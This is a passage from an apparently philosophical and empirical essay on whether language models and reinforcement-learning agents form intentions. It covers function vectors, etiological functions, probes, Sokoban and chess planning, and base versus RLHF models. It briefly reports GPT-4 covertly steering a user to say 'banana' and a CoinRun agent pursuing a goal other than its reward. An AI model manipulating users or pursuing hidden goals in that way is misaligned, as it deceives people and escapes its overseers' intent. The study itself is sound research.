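Williams applies the list to two kinds of internal state, function vectors and output features. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* describes a function vector as a compact representation of a task, carried by a few attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text). If a prompt lists pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", the model forms a vector for the task of giving opposites. When researchers insert that vector while the model processes the single word "common", the model produces "rare". An output feature promotes a particular later word, such as the last word of a rhyming line that the model has not yet begun.

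Iwan Williams's preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?* reports mixed results, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. It finds fairly good evidence for distance in time, abstraction and planning, and some evidence for directive function. The evidence for abstraction may be weaker than it looks, at least for function vectors. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that the attention heads that drive a task are different from those that represent the same concept across prompt formats. Function vectors, built from the first set of heads, steered the model more strongly on prompts like those they came from. Vectors built from the second set had smaller effects but carried over to other formats more consistently. A function vector therefore seems to combine the task with the format of the examples, whereas an intention to give the opposite of a word doesn't depend on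 how the question is laid out.

Both candidates do worst on commitment. Before a model writes a rhyming line, features for several possible end words are active at once, and each partly influences what follows. The model then outputs probabilities, and a program samples from them. Williams suggests that ten runs might produce the favoured word seven times and other words three times. On this view, the features bias the outcome but do not commit the model to it.

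Sampling alone doesn't rule out commitment, since a person who has firmly decided to hit the centre of a dartboard will still miss sometimes. Removing the randomness wouldn't create commitment either. If the program always took the most probable token, all ten runs would end in the same word, but the features at the start of the line would be unchanged. The better evidence for Williams's view is that the rival features are active and influential at the same time, though Williams allows that researchers may yet find another state that selects one of them.

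### Selection history and present use

Training might affect a state's directive function, and "function" can be understood in two senses. In one sense, a state's function is what it does, so a state that makes "rabbit" more likely has the function of producing "rabbit". In a richer sense, a function is what something is supposed to do. The heart makes a thumping noise and pumps blood, but only pumping is its function. A common explanation is that hearts exist today because pumping helped earlier animals survive. Philosophers call a function that comes from a history of selection an etiological function.

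Teleosemantics, a family of theories about mental representation, uses such functions to explain what a state represents. If a pattern of activity in frogs' brains spread because it carried information about flies, then it represents flies, even when a passing pellet sets it off. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that training can fill the role of natural selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce the loss much as evolution keeps the traits that improve survival. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and weight updates are not, since both processes create a standard of normal and abnormal performance.

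This gives the argument about reinforcement learning the premise that step 5 lacks. When a model trains on prediction, the text already exists, and the model's states cannot change it. If a state encodes "rabbit" but the passage has "habit" instead, the update changes the model to fit the passage. Training keeps a state that encodes later words because the state matches text that someone else wrote. The same state may push the model towards "rabbit" when the model later generates text, but, as Williams notes, that push could be a side effect of something useful for prediction.

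In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes the text, and its states affect what it writes. If a state leads the model to end a story in a certain way and the story earns a reward, the update strengthens whatever produced that ending. Training then keeps the state because of what it made the model write. On the etiological view, this can give the state a directive function, which pure prediction never could. Williams therefore suggests that some language models may have states with directive functions in the full sense, while others have states that merely cause certain outputs.

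This is the best argument for connecting reinforcement learning with intention, but it does not fully support step 5, partly because reward also selects for descriptive states. An estimate of success helps a model earn reward only if it is accurate, so its function is to match the world. The same is true of states that encode what a user wants or what a file contains. A history of reward can therefore give some of a model's states a directive function without giving one to all of them.

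It is also unclear which part of a model's training history determines a state's function. Most of a post-trained model's representations come from prediction. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that a representation can survive post-training even when the reward doesn't depend on it, so a state's survival doesn't show that reward selected it. To attribute a directive function to a state on historical grounds, researchers would have to show that the reward created it, changed it or kept it from disappearing.

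A harder problem is that reinforcement learning can update a model in the same way prediction does. Training a model to predict a text y moves its weights in the direction ∇ log π(y), which makes y more probable. In the simplest form of policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the model samples y and its weights move in the direction r(y) · ∇ log π(y), where r(y) is the reward. If the reward is always 1 or 0, each update is either zero or the same update that training to predict y would make.

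Suppose a developer trains a model this way, saves each rewarded text, and then trains a second copy of the starting model by prediction on those texts in the same order and with the same step sizes. The two models end up with identical weights, but the states helped determine which texts appeared only in the first run, since the second used a fixed list. A strict etiological view implies that only the first model has directive states, although no experiment on the two networks could distinguish them. A defender could accept this, since a forged banknote may also be physically identical to a real one, or could reply that the second model inherits its functions from the first. But if intentions are supposed to explain a model's behavior, it is awkward for them to depend on a fact that doesn't affect that behavior.

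*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects the appeal to history. It argues that AI systems are artefacts, so their functions come from what people design, deploy or use them to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only on next-token prediction. The function of a component inside the chatbot is whatever it contributes to that task, even if nobody knows the component exists. For example, Roman concrete resists seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that stop cracks. On this account, forming those structures was the minerals' function, even though the builders knew nothing about them.

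Functions of this kind still allow for error, since a component malfunctions when it fails to make its usual contribution. The paper's main argument for them is that they suit interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers in this field mostly want to explain how a model performs the tasks people now use it for, and its training history may be irrelevant to that.

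The paper derives these functions from the intentions of designers, deployers and users, and doesn't address whether AI systems have intentions of their own. Applying its view to that question would make training history irrelevant to step 5. A state that steered a base model towards a rhyme would have a directive function if someone were using the model to write poems, while the same kind of state would have a descriptive function in a post-trained model used only to measure how probable other people's sentences are. A state's function could therefore change without any change in the network.

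That flexibility makes deployment a poor basis for intentions. The way people use a component may explain what it is for without showing whose aim it serves. A thermostat's setting, for example, has a directive function because people use it to control the temperature, but the intention is theirs. And if a model steered its output towards something that none of its developers or users wanted, the state that caused this would have no deployment function, even though this is the case in which people most want to know whether a model has intentions of its own.

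Both sides can at least agree on what a state does when the model runs. A directive state has to affect the output under either theory, and experimenters can measure that effect.

### Simulated authors

However, affecting the output is not enough to make a representation an intention, because representations of other people's intentions can also affect it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), citing Jacob Andreas, finds it plausible that language models learn to model communicative intentions in order to predict upcoming words. Andreas thinks a base model sometimes infers, roughly and partially, what a text's author believes, wants and intends. Those inferences influence the model's predictions, so they are related to the text it generates in the same way that a person's intentions are related to what that person says.

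If this is right, intention-like states appear before reinforcement learning, although the intentions belong to the imagined writer. Similarly, an actor playing a murderer represents an intention to kill and lets it guide what they say and do, without having that intention themselves. The actor does have other intentions, such as to give a good performance, whereas a base model might have no intentions of its own.

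*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* similarly holds that a model could represent communicative intentions without intending to refer to anything. Some philosophers might say that such an intention requires consciousness, a representation of oneself or goals of one's own. The paper leaves the question open but warns against holding models to a higher standard than children, whom people readily credit with referring to things.

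Experiments also show that a model can represent an intention without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examines cases in which a model responds to the literal content of a user's message and misses what the user was trying to achieve. Probes could recover the user's intent from the model's activations even when the model's default answer did not act on it. The information appeared several layers before the layer at which it drove the output, and steering could make the model use it. The intent in that study was the user's, not the model's. So when a probe recovers an intention from a model, the intention may be someone else's, and the model may not be acting on it.

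### Dispositions to act

Looking for intentions in single internal states may be a mistake. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching internal states to categories such as belief and intention is too fragile unless behaviour supports the match.

Goldstein and Levinstein give behaviour a similar role. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but treat as a separate question whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require. They consider interpretationism, the view that a system has such attitudes if they best explain what it does. On this view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Internal states don't directly matter,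 so a model could represent a great deal and still have no intentions if its behaviour were too disorganised to promote any goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can have scope for action even though they produce only text. Some models control robot arms, and a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. It is harder to establish whether what models write is consistent enough to attribute beliefs and desires to them. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with bargaining games in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the responder. A later version made the same offers either way, but asked for less as responder if it had previously been the proposer. They take such results as suggestive of planning, but not decisive.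 A player pursuing a steady goal might well adjust after seeing the other side of the game, but so might a system that continues a transcript in which one player has already had both roles.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact behavioural criterion. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, some other action would have been at least as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. Suppose growth is worth 5 units to her and the effort of watering takes away 1. Watering then gives her 4 and doing nothing gives her 0. If the plants were certain to grow regardless, doing nothing would give her 5, which is at least as good as 4, so she intends the growth. Watering also makes the path wet. If the path were certain to get wet regardless, doing nothing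 would still give her 0, which is worse than 4, so the wet path is a side effect.

In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. U is how good the result is for the agent. The second condition keeps side effects out and also covers actions with several reasons. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and reduce their taxes, and no single one of these might be enough. All three are then intended, but the charity's newsletter isn't.

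This definition depends on what the agent values and believes, which nobody can read directly from a language model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* therefore adds a behavioural version, in which experimenters fix the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. The two versions agree if the system chooses the best policy however experimenters change its environment, and changes policy only when this makes it strictly better off. Real models meet these conditions only approximately, if at all.

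The researchers told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on if the user mentioned an apple. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". The definition also covers steps towards a goal. In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys and moved on once the user had said the word.

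It also separates what a system intends from what its training rewarded. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When experimenters put the coin right in front of it, the agent kept running to the end. It hadn't intended to get the coin, even though that was all it had been rewarded for. So even if reinforcement learning produces intentions, we can't tell what they are from the reward.

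The method can attribute the wrong intention. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but more plausibly the added sentence made it recognise the explosive or give more weight to avoiding harm. The paper also acknowledges that the behavioural definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat, for example, meets the definition because it turns off the heating if the room is certain to stay warm.

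Base models pose a further problem, because a good predictor would continue the banana game in much the same way. People trying to elicit a word stop once they hear it, and a transcript would reflect that. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) reports a related test, using multiple-choice questions. A model scored a point if it first chose a helpful action and then switched to a different helpful action on learning that the first had already happened. For instance, a model that advised a painkiller for a headache should suggest something else if the user had already taken one. Fine-tuned models scored higher and more consistently than base models, but when the prompt included a few worked examples, some of the larger base models did about as well as their fine-tuned versions.

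Part of the gap therefore seems to reflect information in the prompt about the situation, rather than a capacity that only fine-tuning creates. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning of chat models usually includes imitation learning too. The smallest models did worst, so the score partly measures reasoning ability.

### A forecast, an estimate of success and an intention

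Suppose a model is halfway through writing a detective story, which a judge will reward if it is good. A probe on the model's internal states indicates that the captain will turn out to be the thief. The state the probe detects could be any of three things, or a mixture of them.

Suppose a model writing a story represents the captain as the thief. This representation could be a forecast, such as a 0.8 probability that the story will name the captain as the thief. It could be part of an estimate of success, such as a 0.6 probability that the judge will reward the story, perhaps because stories with guilty captains tend to score well. Or it could be an intention to make the captain the thief.

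New information affects the estimate of success, the forecast and the intention differently. If the model learns that the judge now rejects nearly everything, the estimate of success should fall, but the forecast and the intention need not change. If an experimenter inserts a sentence that gives the captain an alibi, a forecast that treats the alibi as evidence about the ending should fall. A writer who intends the captain to be guilty would instead try to overcome the alibi, for instance by revealing that the witness lied. If the experimenter inserts a confession by the captain, the forecast should rise almost to 1, while a writer with the intention has achieved it and can stop planting clues.

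A writer who intends the captain to be guilty can also forecast that the captain will turn out to be guilty. That forecast should hold despite the alibi, because the writer knows they will deal with it.

The accounts of Bratman, Williams and Ward and colleagues suggest four tests for such a state.

| Test | What an experimenter does | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Changes the state from "captain" to "cook" | The story later names the cook |
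| Preparation | Makes the same change and reads the pages before the ending | The clues now point to the cook |
| Settling | Looks for states that favour other suspects | One suspect remains, and states for the others no longer affect the text |
| Outcome-sensitivity | Inserts an alibi for the captain or, in a separate run, a confession | The model gets round the alibi, and stops planting clues after the confession |

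The control test is for directive function in the minimal sense that the state affects what it represents. The preparation test comes from the link between intentions and means, and the settling test comes from commitment. The outcome-sensitivity test draws on both Bratman's point that agents track their success and the guaranteed outcomes of Ward and colleagues. Williams's other two properties, abstraction and distance in time, provide no test because a forecast can be as abstract and as distant as an intention.

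A base model could pass the first two tests by predicting well. Let s be the story so far, and let e stand for the possible endings. The probability of the next word w is then

P(w | s) = Σ P(e | s) · P(w | s, e),

where the sum runs over the endings. If the model computes its predictions in roughly this way, it has a state that encodes P(e | s), its belief about where the author is heading. An experimenter who changes this state so that all the probability falls on the cook leaves only the term P(w | s, cook). The model now writes as authors write when the cook did it. Such authors plant clues against the cook and finally name the cook, so the model does too. It passes control and preparation, although its state is a forecast of what an imagined author would do.

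The formula doesn't require settling. All the endings stay in the sum, and each affects the next word in proportion to its probability. An alibi is simply more evidence. Suppose that authors insert one at this point in 10% of stories in which the captain is guilty and 30% of stories in which the cook is. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of the captain from 0.80 to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.57.

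If a model still named the captain about as often as before and wrote its way around the alibi, its behaviour would not fit this forecast. A transformer can behave this way because the activations it computed before the alibi stay the same, and later positions can still draw on them. The test measures whether those later positions follow the earlier choice or revise it.

A transformer computes the same activations whenever it reads the same text, and chance enters only when a program samples a token. Experimenters can therefore observe when a model fails to settle on an outcome. If many runs from the same halfway point name the captain 80% of the time and the cook 20% of the time, the model's states at that point have probably not settled on either, unless the stories about the cook began as slips that the model then tried and failed to correct. But a model that names the captain every time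 has not necessarily settled on that outcome, because it may just be a confident predictor.

A base model can sometimes pass the last two tests as well. If the prompt includes an author's note that the captain is guilty, the alibi is no longer evidence about the ending, and a good predictor will expect the author to work around it. Authors also stop planting clues after a confession, so a base model can easily imitate that half of outcome-sensitivity. The tests are more informative when the text leaves the target open and researchers give the base model and the post-trained model the same text. If only the post-trained model then keeps to one ending and returns to it, the prompt cannot explain the difference.

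## Small networks and game-playing agents trained by reward

In small artificial tasks, researchers can work out the correct belief or the best plan and check a probe's readings against it. They can't do this for a language model trained on ordinary prose. Most networks in these tasks also learn from reward alone, with no text or recorded behaviour to imitate, so a state that encodes their future actions can't be a forecast of what an imagined author would do.

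### Beliefs without a prediction stage

According to step 4, a model's states do not describe a generating process once reward has replaced prediction as the training objective. Networks that never learned to predict their inputs are a good test of that claim.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, used a task that neuroscientists had given to mice. A drink arrives between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds after an odour, except on a tenth of trials, when no drink comes. An ideal observer tracks 25 hidden states, which record whether a drink is on its way and how long the wait has lasted. If two seconds pass with no drink, the probability that none is coming rises from 10% to about 21% by Bayes' rule. After 2.8 seconds, the observer can be certain that none is coming.

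The networks were recurrent, with a fixed list of numbers as memory. Every fifth of a second they received an odour, a drink or nothing, and they had to output a single number V, the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusted the weights to shrink the error

r + γV′ − V,

where r is the reward at this step, V′ is the network's own estimate one step later, and γ (here 0.93) is the discount for each step of delay. This method never compares the network's states with the correct belief, and it never requires the network to predict the next input.

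After training, a linear readout of the network's 50-number memory accounted for 67% of the variation in the correct beliefs, up from 41% before training. In a version of the task with no omitted drinks, the figure rose from 38% to 61%. These fits are looser than those in transformers trained on prediction. But V is one number and the belief is 25 numbers, so a network could estimate V with much less information than the belief contains. Networks with only two units estimated V accurately, though their states matched the beliefs much less well. Learning to estimate reward therefore seems to encourage belief states in networks large enough to hold them, but does not require them.

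The same experiments give reason for caution about probes, because linear readouts could also recover the beliefs from networks with random, untrained memories if the experimenters scaled the random weights suitably. Such a network reacts to each input for a long time in many different ways, and a readout can combine those reactions into almost any signal. The trained networks differed in how their states changed. When no drink follows an odour, the correct belief returns to "waiting for the next odour" after about 15 steps. The trained networks roughly followed this schedule, while the best random ones took around 200 steps to settle.

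Unlike those networks, which only watched, the recurrent networks that Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* also acted. In one task, an agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, where it sees whether the treasure is up or down at the far end. It must remember this while it walks down a long corridor. The network learned to estimate the future reward for each available action, and its policy was to take the action with the highest estimate.

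The researchers measured how many bits of information the network's memory carried about the correct belief. The maze has 102 possible states, so the maximum is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network with less than 5 earned the maximum reward. An ideal observer is never uncertain in this maze, so the correct belief is the true position and layout. But information and reward also rose together in a version where the agent moved at random 30% of the time, and in a mountain walk where it received only noisy readings of its altitude.

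Reward can therefore produce states that describe a generating process even without a prediction stage, so step 4 is false as a general claim about reward training. But both sets of networks learned to estimate future reward, which is a kind of prediction. An agent needs to remember little more than "up" or "down" to reach the treasure, but to estimate the discounted reward it also needs to know how far away the treasure is. Lambrechts and colleagues note that such estimates generally require a richer summary of the past than the best policy does. GRPO, the usual algorithm for reasoning RL, trains a policy without a separate estimate of this kind, so it may do less to preserve a language model's beliefs. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results for methods that train a policy directly, but did not test them.

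The beliefs in these experiments also concerned an outside environment, whereas the more plausible version of step 4 concerns a model's own future words.

Hennig and colleagues' networks also pose a problem for step 5. They learned only from reward and their states encode the future, yet they could not act, so they could not intend anything. Their V only estimates success, and the four tests don't apply to it because the networks have no later actions for it to control or prepare. A defender of the argument could reply that step 3 is about reward for a model's own output, which these networks never received. The maze agents did receive such reward, but the researchers measured only their beliefs about the current state and made no changes to them, so none of the four tests has been run on these agents.

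### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box sits on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning alone, over 250 million moves, without being given a simulator of the game or a search procedure. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a very similar agent with rewards of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box placed on a target, −1 for each box removed from one, and −0.1 for every move.

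The agent's network is recurrent and has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. It runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes to decode two things about each square. One is whether the agent will step onto it later in the level, and if so, from which direction. The other is whether the agent will push a box off it, and if so, in which direction. They labeled the squares using what the agent went on to do. Probes that read only the stored numbers for one square did far better than probes that read the board itself. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

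The routes developed over successive ticks, several at a time, extending forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some levels, a longer route replaced an obvious one that was blocked. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for its first five turns, the decoded routes matched its later moves increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks. These representations formed at about the stage of training when extra time began to help the agent solve more levels.

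To test whether the agent used the routes, Bush and colleagues wrote different ones into the network. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer alternative. They added the pattern the probe had learned for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction on the first square of the long route. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar size had the same effect in about 30% of attempts for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

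These were simple levels built for the purpose. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues could predict at least 90% of box pushes 50 moves ahead. Changing a predicted push changed what the agent did in 49% of cases. The edits seemed to fail when the new push would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers tried all the alternative directions and counted any that worked. Their probe also predicted the agent's own steps fairly well, but changing a predicted step had the intended effect in only 7% of cases, or 21% when any successful alternative counted.

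A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains part of this gap. It shows that the routes can be read without a probe. Each channel stores one number per square, and in certain channels a high number means that a box or the agent will move from that square in a particular direction. The probes had combined these channels with others that merely correlated with them. Directly editing the agent's movement channels worked in 53% of cases. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10%.

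By the four tests, these routes come closer to intentions than anything in the other small networks. They pass the control test, since changing a route changes the corresponding moves. There is also reasonable evidence of preparation. To push a box to the right, the agent must stand on its left, so a successful edit to a box's route must also have changed the agent's walk to the box. However, the experimenters suppressed the short route at every step, which partly caused the change in behavior.

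The agent settles on one route through an identifiable mechanism. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both are active at first. Channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, and the slightly stronger route suppresses the other within two moves. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues cut the connections between the two sets of channels, both routes stayed active. This inhibition applies only to imminent moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels store the second push until the agent has completed the first. Human intentions similarly exclude conflicting plans but leave room for compatible ones.

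The evidence for outcome-sensitivity is less clear. When Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues stopped inserting a worse route, the agent usually found a better one and followed it. This fits an intention to solve the level, with the route as a replaceable means. The researchers suggest a simpler explanation, that they had edited only the current square and the rest of the network still encoded the old route. The experiments don't show whether the agent would drop the means once it had secured the outcome, because a level ends as soon as the last box is in place.

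The agent's pacing is further evidence that it uses the routes as plans. Early in some levels it walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward by 0.1. At the start of such a circle, its decoded plan is worse than at comparable moments (a score of 51% against 68%), and the plan then improves about 60% faster than usual. Making the agent wait six turns first removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent thus seems to have learned to delay irreversible pushes until a plan is ready, which would be odd if the routes were just a by-product that predicted its behaviour.

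However, the same numbers resemble an estimate of success. Positive values spread from targets along the routes that lead to them, negative values spread from obstacles, and the network selects the route with the higher value. These values are an inaccurate estimate of reward because they ignore the penalty for each step. The network tends to select short routes only because they connect a box to its target first. In this network, a single set of activations serves as both a plan and a rough estimate of which plan is good, so a forecast, an estimate of success and an intention need not be three separate states.

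### Look-ahead in a chess network trained by imitation

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, contains a network with a similar ability to look ahead, but the network was trained differently. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token. Its policy output gives a probability for every legal move, and its value output predicts whether the player will win, draw or lose. In normal play, the engine combines these outputs with a tree search that explores possible continuations and visits promising moves more often.

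Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. They explain that this version was trained by supervised learning on searches guided by an earlier network. According to Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, training moved the policy for each position towards the share of search visits each move received, using the same cross-entropy loss that trains a base model on text. It also moved the value output towards the result of the game. Jenner and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to work from the current board alone.

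The policy they studied was therefore never rewarded for its own moves. Reward influenced it indirectly, because the search favours moves with better predicted results. The policy resembles a base model trained entirely on the work of one excellent planner.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. A probe predicted the destination square of the third move (the solver's second, after the opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. They then replaced the activations on that square with activations from a slightly altered board. On average, this reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. They also found an attention head that carries information from the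 third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting a single number in that head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

This is evidence of preparation, since the network chooses its first move partly because of the third. The experiment did not test control, because it damaged the representation of the third move instead of replacing it with that of a different move and checking what the network later played.

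It seems doubtful that the network settles on one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. Probes could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and interfering with its representation still made the correct first move less likely. But the last layers shifted the output towards safer play, usually replacing a sacrifice or an attack with a quiet move. When the researchers changed the activations to counter this shift, the network solved 72% of the puzzles.

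In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value output also gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. A network can thus represent the winning line and estimate that it is more likely to succeed, yet choose a different move, even when that representation has a measurable effect on its output. The training data does not seem to explain the error either, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these positions, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average.

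Outcome-sensitivity does not really apply here, because this network processes each position from scratch and retains nothing between moves. After a forced deviation, it would process the new board in the same way. Its play could look like the steady pursuit of one plan even though it had computed a new plan at every move.

If imitating a good planner is enough to give a network Leela's ability to represent later moves and choose earlier ones to suit them, then finding that ability in a language model after reinforcement learning doesn't show that the reward created it.

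### Networks that predict first and earn reward afterwards

Li, Zheng and colleagues trained small transformers in the same order as language models, first on prediction and then on reward. These transformers treated information irrelevant to the reward differently than networks trained on reward alone did.

Lambrechts and colleagues added variables to some of their tasks that drifted randomly and did not affect reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the networks' memories held less and less information about these variables, and the decline continued long after the agent reached its best performance. The pretrained transformers, by contrast, kept such information in the runs without weight decay.

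The two studies used different architectures and measures, so the comparison is rough, but pretraining plausibly explains the difference. The pretrained transformers began with circuits for a distinction that had helped them predict, and a reward that does not depend on that distinction creates little pressure to remove those circuits. A language model after reinforcement learning is therefore more likely than a maze agent to contain states left over from prediction.

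Li, Zheng and colleagues measured beliefs about a hidden state, not plans. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes closer to measuring plans. It describes a transformer that learned to predict the recorded behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals in a grid world. The recordings did not label the subgoals, but linear probes identified the current one with an accuracy that jumped from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers. The researchers probed the frozen network before it had received any reward, so the subgoals it represented were those of the recorded agents. The results therefore do not show what reward does to such a representation. Reward might turn a forecast of another agent's subgoal into a subgoal of the network's own, or leave the forecast intact and add a new representation beside it.

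That question does not arise for the Sokoban agent, which had no forecasts before training. Its routes can only have come from reward, so they show that reinforcement learning can produce states with most of the features of an intention. They don't show that it does so in a network whose existing forecasts could serve the same purpose. If a language model already represents the likely end of a story and writes towards it, training could increase reward just by changing which endings the model represents as likely.

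The Sokoban network also had advantages that a language model lacks. Its memory has a place for every square of the board, so it can store a route almost as a map. Like the maze agents, it learned to estimate future reward as well as to choose moves. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Wavering between two routes is unusually harmful in Sokoban, because following half of one plan and then half of another can leave a box permanently stuck. A language model that represents two possible endings at the start of a paragraph can usually still reach either one.

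## Probes and output statistics before and after post-training

Developers of many language models publish both the base model and the assistant made from it. Researchers can give both the same prompts and measure how much of each model's later text probes can predict from its internal states. If reinforcement learning turned forecasts into intentions, one might expect probes to predict more of the assistant's later text than of the base model's. The first broad comparison found this, but the assistant's text was also easier to predict without looking inside the model.

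### The first broad comparison

Li, Shi and colleagues compared Llama 2 with two assistants built on it, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and compared OLMo with its own RLHF version. They measured perplexity on nine bodies of text. Three resembled pretraining data (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two contained news stories and papers that appeared after the models were built, one contained instructions, and three contained chat. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as one choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The RLHF models stayed worse on this measure even after further training.

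Perplexity can rise because a model's probabilities have become too extreme, even if it still ranks the possible next tokens well. To check this, the researchers had the Llama 2 models predict the last word of story passages and counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one. RLHF raised the average from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model, so it made the ranking worse too.

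The RLHF models were more confident than the base models only on text they had written themselves. There they gave their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed well below 0.7 on their own text. On text written by people, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models.

The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p. With p at 0.7 for base models and 0.9 for RLHF models, both produced similar proportions of distinct short phrases. But on average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in about 60% of the RLHF answers, nearly twice the base models' rate. About a quarter of the RLHF answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence.

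Software for aligning biological sequences showed that the shared phrases also tended to come in the same order, with the most overlap near the beginnings and ends of answers. Li, Shi and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and think they serve as an outline for the answer, but habit could produce the same pattern. Someone who ends every letter with "I look forward to hearing from you" may not be thinking of that sentence while writing the first line. Repeated phrases show that a model's outputs are concentrated, but not that its early states encode the phrases or that the earlier text prepares for them.

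To examine the models' states directly, the researchers trained linear probes on layer 28 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B and its RLHF version, using 100,000 tokens from each of two datasets. At each position, the probes predicted the tokens one, two and three places after the one the model was about to produce. Probes on the RLHF model predicted that model's own text more accurately than probes on the base model predicted the base model's text. When the researchers swapped the texts, probes on the base model predicted RLHF text more accurately than probes on the RLHF model predicted base text.

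### Why predictable text is easy to probe

Suppose that at some point in an answer, a base model writes "However" and "But" equally often, while an assistant writes "However" 90% of the time and "But" otherwise. If a probe on the base model's states predicts the right word 80% of the time, a probe on the assistant can score higher by always predicting "However", which is right 90% of the time, even if it has learned nothing from the assistant's states.

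Mutual information measures the difference. If Y is the later word and S is the state, then

I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For the base model, H(Y) is 1 bit. A probe that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it has extracted 0.28 bits from the state. For the assistant, H(Y) is only 0.47 bits to begin with. Even a perfect probe could extract no more than that, and a probe with 90% accuracy may have extracted nothing.

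Judging by the top-token probabilities, this effect could be large. If the most likely token always had a probability of 0.9, guessing it at each step would get all of the next four tokens right about 66% of the time. At 0.7, the figure is 24%. The probe experiment looked up to four tokens ahead, so a large gap could appear at the fourth token even if the two models plan the same amount. Li, Shi and colleagues themselves explain the better probe scores by saying that RLHF models "generate a future that is more predictable".

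They also argue that an agent pursuing a long-term goal has to make its own future actions predictable to itself. That may be true, but a predictable system isn't necessarily pursuing a goal. The probe result is therefore compatible with planning but doesn't establish it.

### Controls for predictability

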